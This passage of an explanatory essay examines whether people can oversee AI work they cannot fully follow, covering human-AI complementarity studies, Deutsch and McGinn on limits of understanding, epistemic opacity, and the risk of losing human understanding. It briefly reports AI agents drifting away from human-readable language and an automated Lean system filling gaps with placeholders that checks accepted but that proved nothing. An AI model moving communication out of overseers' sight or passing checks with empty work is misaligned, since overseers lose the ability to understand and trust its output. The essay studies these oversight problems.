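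The gain over the model alone was 0.4 percentage points, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance. The rule failed because the model's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. On the deception questions, its confidence had an AUC of about 0.5, which means it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 3,957 questions and 416 people. The tasks included spotting unsafe plans, deception and bias. A Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic was 65.3% accurate, and committees of three people were 62.5% accurate. The committees were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of questions, so always choosing the correct answer when only one of them was right would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers excluded tasks that models already did well,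 so the possible gain from combining people and models may be smaller in ordinary use.

In tests of 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures, even the best selection rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than using only the better of the two sources.

Showing people the model's suggestions didn't solve the problem either. In one condition, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short explanation. For every 1,000 questions, this is roughly how many the committees answered correctly:

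| | Model right (653 questions) | Model wrong (347 questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People with suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |

The total barely changed, but the number of model errors that people could correct fell by almost half. A company that already has the model's answers gains only from those corrections. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people rarely chose the right one. On one set of deception questions, they chose it in only 11% of the cases where they picked a suggestion.

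In another condition, a Gemini model divided each task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one collection of general-knowledge questions, Gemini had filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its work. People also recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's divided tasks. Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed.

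The smaller study supports the same conclusion. When Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The paper suggests that splitting questions avoided this problem because people didn't see the model's answers. That explanation is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere describes showing people those answers.

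Evidence may be more useful to people than a verdict. Shi and colleagues cite Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), who found that people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion. Another option is to record a person's own answer before showing them any advice. Shi and colleagues want to test both methods on wrong answers in which the model is confident, because a rule based on the model's confidence may never send those to a person.

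## Whether some machine work would stay beyond human understanding

A critic or a well-designed procedure can help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, but some work may be beyond them even with help. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such work could exist. Some think a person with enough time and memory could understand anything a machine could. Others think a different kind of mind could have ideas that no human could grasp.

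### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, describes people as *universal explainers*, who can understand anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online forum discussion, quotes the main argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch is replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality could be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

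Deutsch thinks the claim that some machine work would stay beyond human understanding could mean only one of two things. The first is that human brains are too slow or have too little memory, which people can make up for with computers, as they long have with pencil and paper. The second is that human brains are the wrong kind, so no extra speed or memory would help. Part of the world would then be inexplicable, an idea Deutsch rejects as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

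Deutsch's reply about speed and memory relies on a result in computer science. A *universal* computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, so a laptop can in principle compute everything a supercomputer can. Deutsch holds that the brain is also universal. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch extends the argument to specialised brain parts. Even if aliens had an organ for some concept that people lack, the organ would work by sending signals and releasing chemicals, and an artificial device could do the same in a human brain.

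Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level in a literacy survey, and asked whether they could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage. He attributed such differences to culture and to what people want to learn. He guessed that an ape could have a human intellect if someone rewired its brain neuron by neuron, though he thought this would be highly immoral.

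Rees was talking about chimpanzees as they are, so a rewired chimpanzee could understand quantum theory without proving him wrong. Similarly, if "people" includes people with rebuilt brains, Deutsch and Rees may not disagree about anyone alive today.

### McGinn's cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that the human mind is by its nature unable to understand some things. He called a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and McGinn saw no reason why evolution should have given humans a mind without such limits.

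His main example was the link between the brain and consciousness. He believed that some property of the brain explains consciousness in an entirely natural way, but that people cannot form a concept of it. People can observe their experience by looking inward, but they cannot observe their brain that way, and they see only tissue when they examine a brain.

McGinn's view is a good answer to the charge of supernaturalism. Quantum theory is natural even though chimpanzees can't understand it, so a natural theory can be out of reach for some minds. Deutsch therefore has to show that human minds have passed a threshold above which there are no further differences in kind. The universality of computers doesn't establish this. One commenter on the forum points out that someone with an endless notebook could calculate a value of the Ackermann function, which follows a few simple rules but grows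 extremely fast, and still not understand the result. Another replies that Deutsch never equated computing with explaining. That seems correct, but it means he needs a separate argument for universal explanation.

McGinn's claim is harder to test. People can't point to a concept that they are unable to form. At most they can notice that they are confused, as they would be by a problem that someone will solve in 50 years. Stronger evidence for closure would be a machine that kept making correct predictions from a theory but failed to teach it to anyone, although the machine might just be bad at teaching.

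### Whether a limit of time differs from a limit in kind

Deutsch accepts that time limits what people can do. He says that many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve.

Lack of time can keep people from understanding a machine's work just as much as lack of ability can. If a proof is so long that understanding every line would take several careers, a few people could share the work, but none of them would have followed the whole proof.

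A better method can overcome a limit of time. Trying every route through 30 cities at a billion routes per second would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe, but ordinary software finds the shortest one almost instantly by ruling out huge numbers of routes together. Similarly, a mathematician may find a two-page argument that replaces a million lines. But a shorter argument wouldn't help if people couldn't form the concepts in it.

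Neither Deutsch's nor McGinn's position addresses the possibility that no short explanation exists. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs that are at least 10 digits shorter than such a string. Fewer than one string in 512 can therefore be the output of such a program, so most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. The endgame tables do have a short rule, but there may be no way to apply it quickly enough for a person to use. In that case, the machine has done more steps than people have, but it doesn't understand anything they are missing.

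It is also very hard to prove that something has no short explanation. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that any consistent system of axioms of the usual kind can prove this for only a finite number of strings, although almost all strings have no short explanation. So even if some machine work always stays beyond human understanding, people may never be able to prove it.

The distinction matters less to someone who has to accept or reject an output this year. Another commenter on the forum imagines explaining to himself as a small child how group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, relates to semiconductors. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols but would have no idea what any of it was for. By the same reasoning, a future version of the commenter with an enhanced brain might understand anything, but couldn't explain it to him as he is now.

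### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes the gap from the less capable party's point of view and doesn't claim that it is permanent. An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* for a person if the person can't hold all of the agent's possible strategies in mind or predict sharply what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy.

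An agent can also be uncontainable without being more capable. It may just search possibilities that people find difficult to explore, which is how Yudkowsky explains most stories about programs doing surprising things. Thompson's circuit, which evolved through random changes and selection alone, fits this description.

In the *strong* form, the agent uses facts that people don't know, and people wouldn't recognise that its plan would work even if they saw it. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. This person would understand a proposal to run cool river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner. The machine compresses a vapour, which makes it hot, and lets it give off heat outdoors until it turns into a liquid. The liquid then evaporates indoors at low pressure and takes heat from the room. Someone who doesn't know how pressure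 affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor, has no reason to expect the machine in the sketch to cool a house.

Yudkowsky specifies that nobody runs the machine or explains it. If someone ran it, anyone in the room could feel the cold air, which would be an outcome test. Explaining it would take longer, but school pupils now learn the physics. The example is therefore about missing knowledge, and it fits Deutsch's view better than McGinn's.

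But switching the machine on shows only whether it cools the room. Many 20th-century air conditioners used chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer. Nobody could have discovered this by feeling the air, and chemists recognised the danger only in the 1970s, decades after the gases came into use. Other plans can't be tested first, so a government considering an irreversible change to the climate has to decide from the sketch.

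### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

People can still make some predictions about a more capable agent. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that a player who always knew exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Anyone who plays worse than the program therefore can't reliably predict its moves without help.

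As a game-playing program gets stronger, an observer becomes less certain of its moves but more certain that it will win. This combination is called *Vingean uncertainty*, after the writer Vernor Vinge. On this view, people can still know some things about minds smarter than their own.

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* compares the former world champion Garry Kasparov with a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player guessing either man's next move can only choose the one that looks best to a weak player, so the guess is the same for both. Believing that Kasparov is stronger changes only the prediction of who will win. A spectator can calculate that prediction from chess ratings without understanding the moves. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91% of the available points.

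People can use an agent's record to predict that it will succeed, even when they can't follow its moves, but only if they know what it is trying to achieve. In chess and Go, the rules define the goal, so people who couldn't explain AlphaGo's move 37 still had good reason to expect AlphaGo to win. For a language model trained on human approval, the same reasoning supports the prediction that people will approve of its answers, but not that the answers will be right. A strong record is also weak evidence of how an agent will do against unusual opponents. KataGo, a strong Go program, lost to some that were much weaker.

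### Processes that nobody can survey

The question of whether people can rely on a process they can't follow also arises in ordinary science. The philosopher Paul Humphreys coined the term *epistemic opacity*. He called a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all the elements that matter for justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

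Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, which involve far more steps than anyone can examine. In a 2004 passage quoted in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*, he attributes this opacity to the need for computational speed and concludes that computational science has to stop insisting on transparency. This is another case where it is hard to separate work that people lack the time to understand from work that they are by nature unable to understand. The obstacle is the number of steps, but people are by nature unable to work through that many.

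The philosopher Juan Durán recounts the usual contrast with mathematical proofs, which mathematicians can and often do survey. That contrast has weakened now that some formal proofs have hundreds of thousands of lines.

One reply to Humphreys is that scientists have long relied on processes they couldn't inspect. Schliesser notes that physicists used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate an answer from many random trials, even when they couldn't in practice follow how the simulations worked. People also can't observe most of what happens in their own brains. Schliesser treats opacity partly as a trade-off between the quality of an output and the resources needed to follow the steps behind it. He expects checking to take more resources as AI solves the easier problems. Using machines to check other machines won't remove the difficulty, because the checking machines will also be opaque and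 will need maintenance and repair.

Large instruments are a more familiar example. The 2016 paper announcing LIGO's first gravitational wave had about a thousand authors, and no one author could have vouched for every mirror, cable and line of code. But each part probably had somebody who could vouch for it, whereas a trained network may have parts that nobody understands. Physicists' experience with large instruments is therefore only limited support for accepting a network like that.

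The philosopher Florian Boge also thinks that AI adds a kind of opacity that simulations don't have. The programmers of a simulation decide which equations to include and what each quantity stands for. A network sets its own parameters during training, so it can be unclear what it has learned as well as how it calculates. For example, researchers still can't fully say which features the X-ray networks use to identify a patient's race.

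Beisbart (2026) writes in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that the epistemology of AI is not yet an established field, although authors from several branches of philosophy have contributed to it. The entry treats AI's contribution to knowledge separately from its contribution to understanding. This allows for the possibility that people could learn from a machine that something is true without understanding why.

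### The case that reliable results are enough

Beisbart's main example is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million shapes, and comparisons with data indicate that many are highly accurate. Given this record, Beisbart thinks it is fair to say that people are justified in believing the next prediction will be true, or at least an excellent approximation. Beisbart is more tentative about whether the program also gives them an understanding of protein folding.

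*Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (Durán, 2023) develops this into a general theory. *Reliabilism* holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. For example, people rely on their eyesight without knowing how the brain processes images. *Computational reliabilism* applies the idea to algorithms: people look for signs of reliability outside the algorithm, such as validation methods. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) had already used the theory to explain why people can trust simulations that are essentially opaque.

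Early in 2020, researchers using a system from the company BenevolentAI proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. Durán (2025) asks what justified choosing it over other drugs, and argues that the choice can be justified without making the algorithm transparent. Randomised trials, which don't require an explanation of how the algorithm works, later found that baricitinib reduced deaths among patients hospitalised with Covid-19.

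The strongest form of this argument is that requiring an explanation can lead to worse results. Suppose one screening program finds 95 of 100 cancers but nobody understands it, while another finds 85 and doctors can follow every step. If the programs are otherwise equally good, a hospital that requires an explanation will miss ten more cancers. The explanation may also be wrong, like the language model's plausible but inaccurate accounts of the pixelated chips. Good test results can therefore be a better reason for trust than an explanation that sounds right.

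Judging a machine by its record works best for a long series of similar results that people can check. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 3,000 checked results without an error to show that the error rate is below 0.1%. Biologists have measured many protein shapes, so they can check a machine's predictions against them. A new theory of physics is a single result, and the same machine may not have produced a comparable set of earlier theories. Durán's indicators could still help, but they would have to come from tests of the theory itself rather than from the machine's record.

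Some people also need more than a correct answer. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that when using a model requires moral justification, reliability must be backed by robust human processes. Marwala (2026), in *Rational Opacity*, writes that a statistically optimal decision can still be unjust if no one can "explain it, contest it, or answer for it". For example, a person refused a loan may want to show that the bank used the wrong income figure, and can't do that by citing the model's average accuracy.

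A similar dispute concerns trust between scientists. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that the usual account of scientific trust requires agents who can take responsibility for their choices, and that opaque AI doesn't fit this account. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, disagrees. A scientist can at least take responsibility for having tested a tool properly, but this is a narrower responsibility than explaining its output.

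*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) lists four reasons to want understanding. It helps people decide what to pursue, act effectively and govern themselves, and it has value as knowledge. Reliable results mainly satisfy the need to act effectively. According to the paper, though, understanding doesn't by itself resolve conflicts of values or make a decision legitimate.

### Discoveries that people cannot read

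Carter's *The Legibility Problem* (2026), an essay by a computational biologist, applies these questions to the future of science. The *legibility problem* is the risk that people become unable to understand the scientific knowledge AI produces. Machines might express their findings in concepts that people don't have, or write them for other machines. Carter worries most that useful discoveries could go unused because AI produces more output than any institution can read or put into practice.

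Carter compares the use of AI in science to the history of chess. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers defeated both grandmasters and supercomputers. By his account, human partners added nothing after AlphaZero appeared in 2017. He expects the current partnership between scientists and AI to be similarly brief. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. Carter recognises this difference but thinks it makes the problem worse, since a scientific machine could change the scientific concepts themselves.

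Carter also writes that discoveries "that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". This is too strong. Metformin, the diabetes drug he uses as an example, is widely used although researchers don't fully understand how it works, and the same is true of the drugs that Prasad lists. To prescribe metformin, doctors need to know the dose, the side effects and which patients it helps. People may be able to use a discovery without understanding why it works, provided they can understand the instructions for using it.

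Carter doesn't want to slow AI down. He proposes new places to store and question its findings, tools for tracking how the concepts of machine science diverge from human ones, and systems built to explain discoveries rather than make them. The explaining systems could turn a comprehension gap into a checking gap, because people would have to judge whether the explanations were correct. One way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps people predict results they haven't seen. If it doesn't, it probably hasn't taught them much, however fluent it is. Doctors in the retina study took this kind of test with new photographs, and grandmasters in the chess study took one with new positions.

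### Whether people will keep trying to understand

In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at EPFL in Switzerland, warned that AI is developing faster than people's understanding of it. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* describes two sources of the problem:

- *Operational opacity* arises when AI systems design and improve other AI systems. People can see that performance has improved, but they find it harder to explain why.
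- *Interactional opacity* arises when AI agents communicate with each other and gradually move away from language that people can follow.

Carter gives an early example of the second from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026. Users registered more than 2.5 million agents, and some of the agents stopped using English. He considers the site much closer to AI slop than to science, so the example shows only that agents can drift away from human language.

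Horvitz and West think that partial understanding is useful if it reveals risks early, even if people don't understand every parameter. They want systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations that people can examine. They also raise the possibility that people "will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", which could happen even if Deutsch is right that people can understand anything.

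In a related argument about mathematics, Park (2026) claims in *Automation Without Understanding* that machines can produce proofs, but understanding is a capacity that people lose if they stop training for it. Park's main example is a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, which is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. For four points, the maximum is five pairs, formed by two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured an upper limit on this number for large n, and in May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture.

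Nine mathematicians who had verified the argument published a companion paper on the same day. They wrote that human experts had to discuss, simplify and improve it before the field could absorb it. Attempts to formalize the proof in Lean then ran into trouble because Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory. One automated system used placeholders for the missing material, which Lean accepted but which proved nothing. Another team finished a version that assumes two deep theorems without proving them, so it shows only that the conjecture is false if those theorems hold.

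Park concludes that formal verification uses up human expertise instead of replacing it, but that conclusion has quickly become outdated. If AI really formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, as de Moura says, people may soon have to write very little of Lean's libraries. They would still need enough expertise to notice when a definition is only a placeholder or a theorem assumes something nobody has proved.

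Another of Park's examples supports the argument better. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers and take the remainder after division, then worked out how it did this. The network had converted addition into rotation around a circle, using the same mathematics that splits an X-ray into waves. The researchers could decode it only because they already knew this mathematics, and without that knowledge the network might have seemed permanently incomprehensible.

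Park also uses the essay to call for American research funding and recommends protecting the training of mathematicians. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its intake by more than half. Park wants AI systems to state the claims behind important decisions in a form that a machine can check, but accepts that a valid proof can still start from false premises or answer the wrong question.

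*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which general human knowledge can eventually vanish even though AI advice remains good. This can happen if the advice is accurate enough and people readily reduce their own effort in response. Making the advice more accurate is therefore not always better for people in the model. They do always benefit from better ways of sharing human knowledge. The result is theoretical and depends on how readily people stop learning when a machine can give them the answer.
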